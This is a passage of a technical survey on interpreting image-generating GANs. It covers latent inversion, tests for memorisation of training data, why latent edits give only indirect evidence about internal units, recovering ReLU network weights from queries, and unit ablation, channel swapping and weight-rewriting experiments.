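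Interpolating between two inverted faces produced good faces, but interpolating between two non-face images failed. Outlines of human faces appeared partway between images of different classes. Abdal and colleagues conjectured that the early layers still build a face-like structure and that the later layers paint over it. An edit that replaced the vectors of the last nine layers supported this, because it carried over colours and textures but did not preserve the shapes of non-face images well. They concluded that only the inverted faces were semantically meaningful.

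Inverted faces can have the same problem. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, found that the search often places faces in parts of W+ where small changes distort the image. To keep the search near vectors that the generator normally uses, they needed a description of how those vectors are distributed. The distribution in W is very irregular, but much of that comes from the mapping network's last operation, which multiplies negative values by 0.2. Multiplying them by 5 undoes it, and the resulting vectors v are approximately Gaussian. If their mean is μ and their covariance Σ, one can add a penalty to the inversion loss, applied in W+ to each layer's vector:

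$$\lambda\,(v-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu)$$

To test this, they generated images from known latent vectors and tried to recover the vectors. The table shows the average results for 20 faces generated from W+.

| Inversion of generated faces | Image error | Distance from true latent vector |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.06 | 228 |
| With the penalty | 0.05 | 31 |

The images match about equally well with and without the penalty, so image error alone could not have revealed that the vectors recovered without it are seven times as far from the true ones. On real faces, the penalty raised the reconstruction error from 0.15 to 0.20. But when 22 people compared images generated halfway between two inverted photographs, they judged the versions made with the penalty more realistic 70% of the time overall and 90% of the time for faces.

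This also makes failed edits on real photographs harder to interpret. An age direction may work on ordinary vectors but fail on an inverted portrait because the search has placed the portrait outside the region those vectors occupy. The failure would then come from the inversion, not from the direction or the generator.

### Comparing training images with held-out images

Smooth interpolation can't rule out that a generator has memorised its training data, but inversion can also test for this. *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network (II)* (2018) used inversion error on test images to compare GANs. A high error can have several causes, such as the generator having memorised its training images or missing part of the data distribution. Comparing the errors on training and held-out images helps distinguish these two, because missing content should raise both errors while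 memorisation should lower only the training error.

Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*. For each image, they searched for the z whose output has the smallest squared pixel difference from it. They then took the median error over the training images and over the held-out ones, and reported the gap as a share of the held-out error. They also used a statistical test to find the probability of seeing such different error distributions by chance. The table shows results for celebrity faces. It includes GLO, the method that trains a generator only to reproduce its training images.

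| Model | Training images | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 26,000 | 1.8% | 0.94 |
| PGGAN | 26,000 | 2.2% | 0.22 |
| GLO | 128 | 97.0% | below 0.001 |
| GLO | 1,024 | 75.9% | below 0.001 |
| GLO | 8,192 | 17.5% | below 0.001 |
| GLO | 26,000 | 3.7% | 0.21 |

The test clearly detects memorisation in GLO when the training set is small, which FID failed to do. Webster and colleagues concluded that overfitting was undetectable in GANs, but it was also undetectable in GLO trained on 26,000 images, and they couldn't train good GANs on the small sets where GLO memorised. The results therefore don't show that adversarial training protects against memorisation, since the number of training images may explain them just as well.

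GLO also shows why a low reconstruction error is not enough. With 26,000 training images, GLO reproduced faces it had never trained on with less than a seventh of the error PGGAN made on faces it had trained on. GLO is simply a flexible generator, much like StyleGAN when one searches W+.

GANs can memorise their training images when training involves little randomness. In *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*, Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020) trained on 12,800 small images and removed most of the randomness by using a fixed set of 12,800 latent vectors and batches of 3,200. For faces, the average pixel difference between a generated image and its nearest training image was 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 255, compared with 32.8 for ordinary batches of 50. Adding noise to the latent vectors during training raised the difference to 35.6 even with the large batches. The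 low-randomness generator also produced a close copy of almost every training image. Yazici and colleagues examined only the outputs for the fixed latent vectors, whereas ordinary GANs train on fresh ones. Their experiment still shows that a GAN can copy training images even though its generator learns only through the discriminator.

The inversion test is reliable only if the search can recover images that the generator can make. In the study by Webster and colleagues, the search couldn't recover any of the images generated by one PGGAN bedroom model, so they excluded that model. For another GAN, the search succeeded on 68% of training images, and restarting it ten times per image raised this to 98%. Without such checks, a poor search could hide memorisation by producing high errors on both training and held-out images.

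Comparing medians also can't protect individual patients, because the median error will hardly change if a generator has memorised ten patients out of 26,000. Testing a single record means deciding whether its error is unusually low, but *GAN-Leaks* (2019) points out that some images are easier to reconstruct than others with any generator. It proposes training a reference GAN on similar but separate data and calibrating the suspect generator's error against the reference GAN's error on the same image. If only the suspect generator reproduces a record well, that record was probably in its training set.

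Membership in the training set is a different question from memorisation. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, measure memorisation by how readily ordinary random noise leads to a copy. For a given image, they look for a whole distribution of noise vectors that reproduce it, with a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each entry, and make this distribution as similar as possible to the standard Gaussian prior. The score is the remaining divergence between the two:

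$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\big(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\log\sigma_i^2-1\big)$$

A score of zero would mean that any random noise produces the image. The score is high if copies come only from a tiny or remote region, which random sampling would almost never reach. This avoids mistaking a flexible generator for one that has memorised an image. The measure assumes that the noise vectors that produce copies follow a single Gaussian distribution, so it can underestimate memorisation when they are scattered over several regions.

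## Why latent edits give only indirect evidence of internal structure

If a latent edit adds a tree to a picture while any noise inputs stay fixed, the change to z caused the tree. When the images G(z) and G(z′) differ, the activations h(z) and h(z′) must also differ at every layer in between, because the later layers, f, turn identical activations into identical images. But an edit can also change activations that have no effect on the image, so identical images don't imply identical activations.

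A latent edit doesn't show which activations carried its effect. The survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami et al., 2020) distinguishes between research on what a model would have produced given different data and research on what it would have produced with different components. Latent edits change the input, so they give only indirect evidence about components, such as whether a generator has a unit for trees.

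### Two generators with the same outputs

Consider a toy generator whose latent vector has two entries, a and b, and whose "image" is also just two numbers, an amount of tree and an amount of sky. Generator 1 has a middle layer with two units, which hold a and b. Its last layer copies the first unit to the tree and the second to the sky. Generator 2 has units that hold a + b and a − b, and its last layer recombines them:

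$$\text{tree} = \frac{(a+b)+(a-b)}{2} = a, \qquad \text{sky} = \frac{(a+b)-(a-b)}{2} = b$$

The table compares the two generators, starting from a = 2 and b = 1.

| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the two units | 2 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Output | tree 2, sky 1 | tree 2, sky 1 |
| Output after raising a to 3 | tree 3, sky 1 | tree 3, sky 1 |
| Output with the first unit set to zero | tree 0, sky 1 | tree 0.5, sky −0.5 |
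| Output with the second unit set to zero | tree 2, sky 0 | tree 1.5, sky 1.5 |

The outputs agree for every a and b, so we can't tell the generators apart by editing latents. Interpolation produces the same sequence of images in both. A classifier-based method would find the same attribute direction for trees in both, and re-scoring would show that moving along this direction never affects the sky. Yet only Generator 1 has a unit for trees. In Generator 2, raising a changes both units, and setting either one to zero damages both the tree and the sky.

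Recording the units during an edit would reveal this difference, but in a larger network a recording still wouldn't be enough to identify the cause. A unit's activation might rise whenever a tree appears, even if the unit has no influence on the image. Bau and colleagues make this point about units that correlate with objects, so they force units on and off to measure what they call an average causal effect.

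The toy case generalises to any generator. Cut it into h and f, and let A be any invertible matrix with one row for each activation at the cut. Then define

$$h'(z) = A\,h(z), \qquad f'(r) = f(A^{-1}r)$$

Suppose a generator computes G(z) = f(h(z)), where h(z) is the vector of activations at one layer and f is the rest of the network. A new generator could multiply those activations by an invertible matrix A and then apply A⁻¹ before f. It would compute f(A⁻¹A h(z)), which equals G(z), so it would produce the same image as the original for every latent vector. If A has no zero entries, it spreads the content of each original activation over the whole layer. With two activations, for example, A could have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). There are infinitely many such matrices, so the same set of images is compatible with infinitely many ways of encoding a door or a tree.

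Even a linear probe on the activations would perform equally well on both versions, because its weights could absorb A⁻¹. Being able to read information about trees from a layer therefore doesn't show that any single unit represents them.

### Recovering a network from its outputs

This argument allows h and f to be any functions, but the layers of a real generator can compute only certain kinds. Many layers apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero. If the toy units did the same, then with a = 1 and b = 2 the ReLU would change the second unit of Generator 2 from −1 to 0. Generator 2 would then output tree 1.5 and sky 1.5, while Generator 1 would still output tree 1 and sky 2, so a single well-chosen input would distinguish them.

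Two kinds of change to the weights of any fully connected ReLU network leave its outputs the same. The first reorders the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections. The second multiplies a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and divides its outgoing weights by the same constant. Neither change mixes a unit that responds to trees with one that responds to sky. If no other changes preserved the outputs, the outputs would determine what each hidden unit computes, apart from its position and scale.

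Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that one can often recover a network's weights in this sense just by choosing inputs and recording the outputs. The method works because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Along a straight line through the input space, the output changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off, and there the slope usually changes abruptly. The algorithm has four steps:

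1. Query the network along long random lines and use a kind of binary search to find the points where the slope changes.
2. Find more such points close to each one and fit a hyperplane through them. On this surface, some unit is exactly at its threshold.
3. Check whether the surface stays flat far away. The threshold surface of a first-layer unit is flat everywhere, while that of a deeper unit bends where it crosses the surface of a unit in an earlier layer. The equations of the flat surfaces give the first layer's weights and biases, up to scale and sign.
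4. Follow the bent surfaces across those of the preceding layer. The size of each bend gives the weight between the two units. Repeat this layer by layer, working out the missing signs along the way.

Rolnick and Körding proved that the algorithm works for almost all fully connected ReLU networks that meet two conditions. Each linear piece of the function must correspond to a single pattern of active units, and the threshold surfaces of any two connected units must cross in the input space. Under these conditions, the algorithm works even when the number of layers and units is unknown.

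Their experiments used small networks, both trained and untrained. They recovered the first layer of networks with two or more hidden layers, where every hidden layer after the first had 10 units. They also recovered the second layer of networks with two hidden layers. The recovered weights were extremely accurate, though the algorithm sometimes missed a small fraction of those in the second layer. However, *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023) reports that the method did not recover the architecture exactly and needed many queries, while an algorithm published by Carlini and colleagues in 2020 needs fewer queries but works only if the architecture is known.

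These results show that inputs and outputs can sometimes reveal a network's internal structure. Someone who recovered a generator's weights could build a copy, set its units to zero one at a time, and see which ones affect the trees in its output.

### Recovery queries and ordinary latent edits

A few dozen latent edits come nowhere near this. For the first layer alone, Rolnick and Körding expect the number of queries to grow in proportion to

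$$n_{in}\Big(\sum_i n_i\Big)\log n_1$$

where n_in is the number of inputs, the sum counts all the neurons, and n₁ is the size of the first layer. In a convolutional network, every position in every channel counts as a separate neuron. A modest generator might have 512 inputs and 100,000 neurons, of which 8,192 are in the first layer. The formula then gives about 460 million queries, before multiplying by a constant that it leaves unspecified. InterFaceGAN's 500,000 labelled faces were an unusually large sample for a study of latent edits, and that sample was random, whereas the recovery algorithm chooses each query on the basis of earlier answers.

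Latent edits also take much larger steps. The number of slope changes along a line grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, so a strip of ten images from a large generator probably skips over thousands of them. The algorithm has to locate these changes precisely and needs the exact numerical output. Rolnick and Körding note that adding noise to the outputs makes it fail. Saving an image with 256 levels per colour introduces similar errors, and a person or classifier judging that a face "smiles more" discards far more information.

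Most image generators don't fit the theory well. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm can treat a convolutional layer as fully connected, but it then ignores that the same small filter applies at every position, and the number of neurons becomes very large. StyleGAN's synthesis network also divides each channel by its own standard deviation, which depends on the input, so its output isn't piecewise linear.

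Few people who study GANs would need to recover the weights, because they usually have them already and can record or overwrite the activations directly.

### Networks whose weights the outputs do not determine

It is also unclear how often a ReLU network's outputs determine its weights, even with unlimited queries. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved that every architecture with a single output and no layer wider than the one before it has at least one network whose function determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling. This holds when the network is compared with non-degenerate networks of the same architecture. The result doesn't establish that every network of that shape has this property. The width condition also excludes typical generators, which expand a short vector into a large image.

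*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) covers architectures in which no layer is narrower than the input, which is closer to the shape of a generator. It proves that some of these networks have no "hidden symmetries", which are ways to change the weights, other than reordering and rescaling neurons, that leave the function unchanged. Such networks occupy a region of positive volume in the space of possible weights, so they aren't isolated exceptions, but the theorem doesn't establish how common they are.

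To estimate how common they are, Grigsby and colleagues used functional dimension, a quantity introduced in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022). It is the number of independent ways in which small changes to a network's weights can change its function. If it is below the maximum for the architecture, rescaling does not explain all the small weight changes that leave the function unchanged. The researchers generated 5,000 random networks of each shape, calculated the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at many inputs, and counted the independent gradients. The table gives the share of networks that reached the maximum. In each network, the input and every hidden layer had the same width.

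| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

These shares may be too low, because testing a finite set of inputs can miss a change but can't produce a false one. When Grigsby and colleagues kept the input at 5 numbers and widened only the hidden layers, as in a generator, the share fell slightly as width increased. All the networks were untrained and had a single output. A generator's thousands of output values might reveal more about its weights.

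Some of the ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't affect what happens when a researcher sets units to zero. If a unit never switches on, its weights can't be known, but it also can't be representing trees. If two connected units are never active together, the weight between them has no effect.

Another ambiguity does affect the result. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, point out that a hidden layer after a ReLU receives only non-negative inputs. Some of its units may therefore never switch off, and these can compensate if another unit is reversed so that it is active exactly when it used to be inactive. A small example shows how this works. If x₁ and x₂ are two non-negative inputs to the layer, then

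$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = x_1 - x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

Suppose an image generator draws an amount of tree equal to ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the values of two units in a layer. One network can have a third unit in that layer that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) directly and is active when there is a tree. Another can have a unit that computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁) instead, which is active only when there is no tree, and add its value to x₁ − x₂ to get the same amount. Both networks have the same architecture and outputs. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both draw 2 units of tree. Setting the third unit to zero removes the tree in the first network but changes nothing in the second, because there the unit was already at zero.

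So even ReLU networks with identical shapes and equal outputs can give different results in an experiment on their units. For one class of networks with two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner and colleagues fully describe which weights give the same function, leaving aside degenerate cases. They also constructed networks in which each pair of consecutive layers has identifiable weights on its own but the complete network does not. No comparable description exists for deeper networks in general. Some theorems, such as the one in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021), guarantee a match, but only for networks that meet stated conditions.

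### How few activations a latent edit can hold fixed

The cleanest way to find out what one unit does is to change it while keeping the rest of its layer fixed. A latent edit usually can't do this because the latent vector has too few entries.

Take a generator with 512 latent entries and a layer of 512 units, each an 8 by 8 grid. The layer has 32,768 activations. For a small edit Δz, the change in the layer is approximately

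$$\Delta r = J\,\Delta z$$

where J is the Jacobian of h, a matrix with 32,768 rows and 512 columns. Whatever Δz is, Δr is a combination of the same 512 columns. The states the layer can reach therefore form a set of at most 512 dimensions, like a bent sheet of paper in a room. Grigsby and colleagues give the exact figure for one linear piece of a fully connected ReLU network that is nowhere narrower than its input. For almost all weights, the dimension equals the number of inputs, unless some layer has fewer active units than that, in which case it drops to the smallest such number.

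Changing one unit while holding the other 511 fixed means keeping 32,704 activations constant by adjusting 512 numbers. In general, no edit can do this. Each unit has 64 activations, and holding each one constant uses up one degree of freedom, so an edit can normally hold only seven other units completely fixed. An eighth would use up all 512. This count is somewhat too low because activations that a ReLU has set to zero usually stay at zero during a small edit. But even if half of the activations were at zero, an edit could hold only about 15 of the other 511 units fixed.

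StyleGAN allows more control because a researcher can edit w separately at each layer. But a layer with 512 channels uses 1,024 style values, one scale and one bias per channel. StyleGAN computes all of them from the 512 entries of w, so an edit to w can't set every channel's style independently.

Latent edits limit what researchers can conclude from side effects. Ageing a StyleGAN face in W can add eyeglasses even though the two attribute directions are almost perpendicular. The same units may help produce both wrinkles and glasses, or separate units may produce them but respond to the same change in w. Both explanations predict the same images, and a latent edit can't change one group of units while keeping the other fixed.

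Setting units to zero directly avoids the problem, since a researcher can leave the rest of the layer unchanged. But the resulting combination of activations may be one that no latent vector produces, so f may respond in a way it never does in normal use. Latent edits don't have this weakness, because h always produces the layer's state from a latent vector, however large the edit.

### Disentanglement and rotated latent spaces

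Many researchers have hoped to train models in which each latent entry controls one property of the image, a goal known as disentanglement. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that images alone are not enough to identify such a representation.

With a Gaussian prior, the argument is short. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, and define

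$$\hat z = Rz, \qquad \hat G(\hat z) = G(R^\top \hat z)$$

If the entries of z are independent standard Gaussians, so are those of ẑ, because its covariance is RRᵀ, the identity matrix. The generators G and Ĝ therefore produce the same images with the same probabilities. Suppose that in G the first entry controls the tree and the second controls the sky, and choose

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

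Each entry of ẑ now changes both the tree and the sky. Apart from the scale, this is the same mixing as in the toy Generator 2, but it happens at the input instead of the middle layer.

A simple rotation doesn't work for a uniform prior like the DCGAN's, because it would move some vectors outside the cube. Locatello and colleagues' theorem covers any prior with at least two entries that are independent and have a probability density. They construct a map T that preserves the prior and makes every entry of T(z) depend on every entry of z:

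$$T(z) = F^{-1}\Big(\Phi\big(R\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z))\big)\Big)$$

F applies each entry's cumulative distribution function, which makes the entry uniform between 0 and 1. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The map converts the entries to Gaussians, mixes them with a matrix R that has no zero entries, and converts them back. Infinitely many choices of R are suitable.

A method that receives only images can't determine whether z or T(z) produced them. If its representation is disentangled with respect to one, it is entangled with respect to the other. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement requires inductive biases, which are assumptions built into the model and suited to the data. They acknowledge that this may not surprise specialists, since similar results already existed for separating mixed signals.

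"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports an experiment with more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, trained on seven sets of simple images whose true properties were known. The experiment compared six methods designed to encourage disentanglement, each with six strengths of its extra penalty and 50 random seeds per setting, and scored the results on six measures. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, and a favorable seed could make a model with a poor setting outscore one with a good setting.

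They also couldn't find a reliable way to pick the good models without labels. Reconstruction error and other label-free scores didn't consistently predict disentanglement. They tried using labels to choose the best setting on one data set and applying that setting elsewhere. The table shows how often a model chosen this way did at least as well as a randomly selected one.

| Measure of disentanglement | Same data set | Random data set |
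|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Random measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Settings carried over to new data helped only a little, since a random choice would succeed about half the time. The study covers autoencoders with ten latent entries and fairly simple images, so its percentages don't apply to GANs.

The theorem has limited bearing on latent edits because it concerns what one can learn from images alone, while someone editing a trained generator also knows which latent vector produced each image. G and Ĝ produce the same collection of images, but they usually produce different images from the same vector, so a single edit can distinguish them. The two toy generators are equivalent in a stronger sense, since their outputs match for every input.

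The theorem also does not show that a trained generator lacks a direction for trees. In the rotated example, changing both entries of ẑ by the same amount changes the tree but not the sky. A researcher with labels can find that direction as easily as the original one, and the labels supply information that the theorem assumes is missing.

The rotation argument explains why we have little reason to expect single latent entries to have meanings in a typical GAN. The training objective depends only on the distribution of images, so it gives G and Ĝ the same value. If z enters only through one fully connected layer, as in PGGAN, the network can compensate for the rotation by changing that layer's weights. BigGAN can't do this, because each layer receives only its own part of z. Its architecture may therefore have biased it toward single entries that were so much easier for Voynov and Babenko's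 assessors to interpret.

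## Measuring and switching internal units

Researchers can test a generator's internal units directly by overwriting their activations. This method is as old as the well-known arithmetic on latent vectors, since the DCGAN paper reports both.

### Removing windows from generated bedrooms

To find out how their bedroom generator represents windows, Radford and colleagues drew 52 boxes by hand around windows in 150 generated bedrooms and recorded the activations at one of the later convolutional layers. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from these activations whether a position was on a window, using positions inside the boxes as positive examples and random positions in the same images as negative ones. The regression gave positive weights to 200 feature maps. Radford and colleagues then generated new bedrooms with the full network and with all 200 maps removed.

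Most of the windows either disappeared or turned into similar-looking objects such as doors and mirrors. The images got worse, but the layout of the rooms stayed much the same. Radford and colleagues concluded that the generator had separated objects well from the scene around them.

The experiment selected feature maps loosely, since any positive weight was enough and a map unrelated to windows has roughly an even chance of getting one. The paper also doesn't report what happens after removing 200 other maps, so some of the effect may be general damage. However, general damage wouldn't obviously turn windows into doors. That may have happened because the remaining maps still encoded something rectangular in the wall.

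### Matching units to objects

*GAN Dissection* made this kind of experiment systematic. Bau and colleagues studied PGGANs trained on photographs of scenes such as churches, kitchens and living rooms. They first looked for units whose activation maps line up with a type of object. A segmentation network marked the objects in each generated image, and the overlap between unit u and object class c is the intersection over union:

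$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

Here r_u↑ is the unit's activation map enlarged to the size of the image, t is a threshold, and s_c(x) marks the pixels that belong to the class. The numerator counts pixels where the unit is active and the object is present, and the denominator counts pixels where either is true, so a perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues used a separate set of images to choose each threshold, making the thresholded map as informative as possible about the object.

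In a dining-room generator, one unit matched tables with an overlap of 0.34. Two regions of equal size with this score share about half their area. The tables had different colours, materials and viewpoints, and some were cluttered, so the unit wasn't just responding to a particular texture. It was one of 31 units out of 512 in its layer that matched tables or parts of tables. A living-room generator had 65 units that matched sofas. To count as a match, a unit had to meet a requirement on pixel accuracy and have an overlap of only 0.05, which for two regions of equal size means sharing about a tenth of their area.

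The object units were concentrated in the middle of the network. In a living-room generator with 14 convolutional layers, the first layer had almost none, though two units tended to respond to the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and their parts. From layer 10 on, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

The method can only find concepts that the segmentation network can label, which here were 336 object classes, 29 parts and 25 materials. To see how much this mattered, Bau and colleagues asked online workers to describe the 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room generator. They gave each unit five to nine descriptions, based on the images in which it was most active. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace".

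The segmentation method confidently labelled 154 of those 201 units, and raters judged 149 of its labels accurate. It missed the other 47, partly because the segmentation network had no suitable label for some of them, such as a unit that responded to the white letterbox stripes at the top and bottom of some images. Bau and colleagues expected better segmentation networks to close this gap.

People can also mislabel a unit. They described one as a sofa unit after looking at the 20 images that activated it most, but across 1,000 images it was active on ceilings more often. Workers did not agree on a word for the remaining 311 units, about 61% of the layer. Some of these may respond to something with no simple name, and others may respond to several things at once.

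### Switching units off and on

Overlap alone doesn't show that a unit helps to draw an object, so *GAN Dissection* also tests sets of units by forcing them off and on. Let U be a set of units and P the positions in the activation grid where the experimenter changes them. If r_rest stands for all the other activations, the two altered images are

$$x_a = f(0,\ r_{rest}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\ r_{rest})$$

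In x_a the units are at zero, which is called ablation. In x_i they are at k, the average activation at positions where the generator draws the object, which is called insertion. The average causal effect is the difference in how much of the object appears:

$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Bau and colleagues divide this by how common the object is, so that they can compare doors with walls. They then have to find the set U with the largest effect. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, far too many to try. So they let each unit be partly switched, by an amount α between 0 and 1. Ablation then multiplies the unit's activation r by 1 − α, and insertion replaces it with αk + (1 − α)r. This makes it possible to search by gradient descent for

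$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha\big(-\delta_{\alpha\to c} + \lambda\,\|\alpha\|_2\big)$$

The penalty, weighted by λ, discourages the use of unnecessary units. The search starts from each unit's overlap with the object, divided by the highest overlap of any unit. To compare objects fairly, Bau and colleagues kept the 20 units with the largest α and set those completely on or off.

In a conference-room generator, ablating 20 of the 512 units in a layer removed most of the people. Ablating other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or most of the windows. Ablating the sets for tables and chairs made these objects smaller and sparser but rarely removed them. Windows were harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. In some types of scene, similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced the windows, much as doors and mirrors did in the DCGAN's bedrooms.

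Failing to remove an object by ablating 20 units doesn't show that it can't be removed, because the generator may use more than 20 units for it. If a conference-room generator uses as many units for tables as the dining-room generator did, ablating 20 would leave some of them working. In a church generator, ablating progressively larger sets of tree units removed more and more of the trees while leaving the buildings in place. The 20-unit limit is a simpler explanation than the one Bau and colleagues suggested, which is that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene must have it, like chairs in a conference room or the windows that building codes require in bedrooms.

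These experiments answer the main objection to latent edits, because the experimenter changes 20 units and holds the other 492 fixed. But they share a weakness with InterFaceGAN, because the same segmentation network helps choose the units and measures the result. Bau and colleagues found that this network makes mistakes on distorted images. For example, it detected sky, ground and buildings in images of bedrooms generated by an older GAN. Leaving out units that were most active on unrealistic images removed these false labels.

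Any method that looks at units one by one has trouble when an object is spread over many units, as with the two toy generators that had the same outputs. Optimising a whole set of units helps when several of them each contribute to the object, but not if every unit contributes to everything, because ablating any set would then damage the rest of the picture. People and curtains could be removed cleanly, which is evidence that this PGGAN isn't organised that way, at least for those objects.

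### Doors on buildings and doors in the sky

Insertion showed, as ablation could not, that the effect of a set of units depends on the surrounding image. Bau and colleagues took the 20 units that best controlled doors in a church generator and set them to values associated with doors at a single position in layer 4. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, angle and material suited the wall around it. It worked best where there was a window or brickwork, and near an existing door it could just enlarge that door. In the sky or on a tree, the same change produced no door.

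Later layers combine these units with the surrounding activations and can cancel the change, so the units don't contain a finished picture of a door. To see where this happens, Bau and colleagues measured how much the insertion changed each later layer compared with its usual activity. The change grew through the network, peaked at layer 12, and was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. They could follow the change across layers but couldn't explain how the generator suppresses the door.

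If forcing a unit on has no visible effect, the unit may be irrelevant, or later layers may have suppressed its effect in that setting. Averaging over many positions would mix the two cases, so Bau and colleagues also reported the effect of the door units separately for each background.

### Exchanging groups of channels between images

In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018), Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues copied the altered activations from another image, instead of setting them to zero or a fixed average, to keep them realistic. Their method, hybridisation, generates two images from random latent vectors z₁ and z₂. At a chosen layer, it replaces one group of the first image's channels with the same channels from the second, and the rest of the network produces a hybrid image.

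Each half of the mixture is then realistic, but the combination may not be. Besserve and colleagues call an intervention faithful if the original generator could have produced every resulting image. They call a group of channels modular if any state of the group can occur together with any state of the remaining channels. If V is the set of states that the layer can reach, E the group and Ē the rest, this means

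$$V = V_E \times V_{\bar E}$$

Replacing a modular group's values with those from any other image leaves the layer in a state it could reach normally. Besserve and colleagues proved that such interventions are faithful if the group and the rest of the layer depend on different latent entries.

Few ordinary generators can meet these conditions exactly. The DCGAN in the study had 150 latent entries, so the states of any layer vary in at most 150 dimensions. If a group is exactly modular, the dimensions of that group and of the remaining channels must total at most 150. But when the first layer connects every latent entry to every channel, each large group will normally vary in all 150 dimensions by itself. Experiments on such generators can therefore only test whether groups are approximately modular.

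Besserve and colleagues found the groups without labels. For each channel, they exchanged its activations between many pairs of images and averaged the absolute change at every pixel to map where the channel affects the image. They smoothed each map and kept the strongest quarter of its pixels. They then grouped channels with similar maps using non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each map as a sum of a few shared patterns.

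In a variational autoencoder trained on celebrity faces, dividing the channels into three groups gave the clearest results, with one group each for the background, face and hair. Swapping the face group put one person's features under another person's hair without a visible seam. To check that the grouping was stable, Besserve and colleagues repeated it on overlapping parts of the data. The two runs put over 90% of the shared channels in the same groups, but agreement dropped considerably with four groups.

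The groups reflect where a channel acts, which isn't always what it represents. Faces in this dataset are roughly aligned, so a group that affects the edge of the head will look like a hair group. The DCGAN's three groups were also stable but matched familiar parts less well. One covered the eyes and mouth together with the top of the head. The hybrids still looked good, so it seems a group doesn't have to match a familiar part to be exchangeable.

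They also measured image quality in a more advanced face generator, BEGAN, where they had to exchange channels in two successive layers to get noticeable effects. The Fréchet Inception distance between the hybrids and real photographs was 2 to 16% higher than for ordinary generated faces. This suggests that the hybrids were nearly as realistic, but not that they were faithful, because the score compares whole collections of images. A more direct test of faithfulness would be to search for latent vectors that reproduce individual hybrids.

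Unfaithful results can also be useful. Besserve and colleagues exchanged channels between a koala image and a teddy bear image in BigGAN to make a picture of a teddy bear in a tree. They wanted such combinations partly to test whether image classifiers rely on the background.

### Changing a rule in the weights

Changing an activation affects only one image, whereas changing a weight affects every image the generator makes. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) changes weights to edit general rules, such as what goes on top of a tower. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) links this work to the failed attempts to put doors in the sky. If the generator has learned rules about where doors belong, researchers can try to change them.

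The method treats a convolutional layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. A key k is the list of input activations at one position, and the value v is the small patch of output activations the layer produces from it. With 512 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 by 3 filters, a key has 512 numbers and a value has 2,304. The weights W relate them by v = Wk. Similar keys tend to occur at similar places in different images, such as the tops of towers.

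Suppose we want the key k* to produce a new value v* while changing the other stored pairs as little as possible. If W₀ is the original matrix, the least-squares solution is

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

C records how often the input channels are active together over many images, and Λ is a column of numbers that makes the new value come out right. The added matrix has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. For a purely linear layer, solving for Λ shows how much the edit affects any other key k:

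$$(W_1 - W_0)\,k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - W_0k_*)$$

The fraction is 1 for the chosen key and close to 0 for keys that share little with it, once C has accounted for patterns common to most keys. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so Bau and colleagues kept the direction C⁻¹k* but found Λ by optimisation. Their program lets a user copy an object, paste it into one image and mark a few similar places where the change should also apply.

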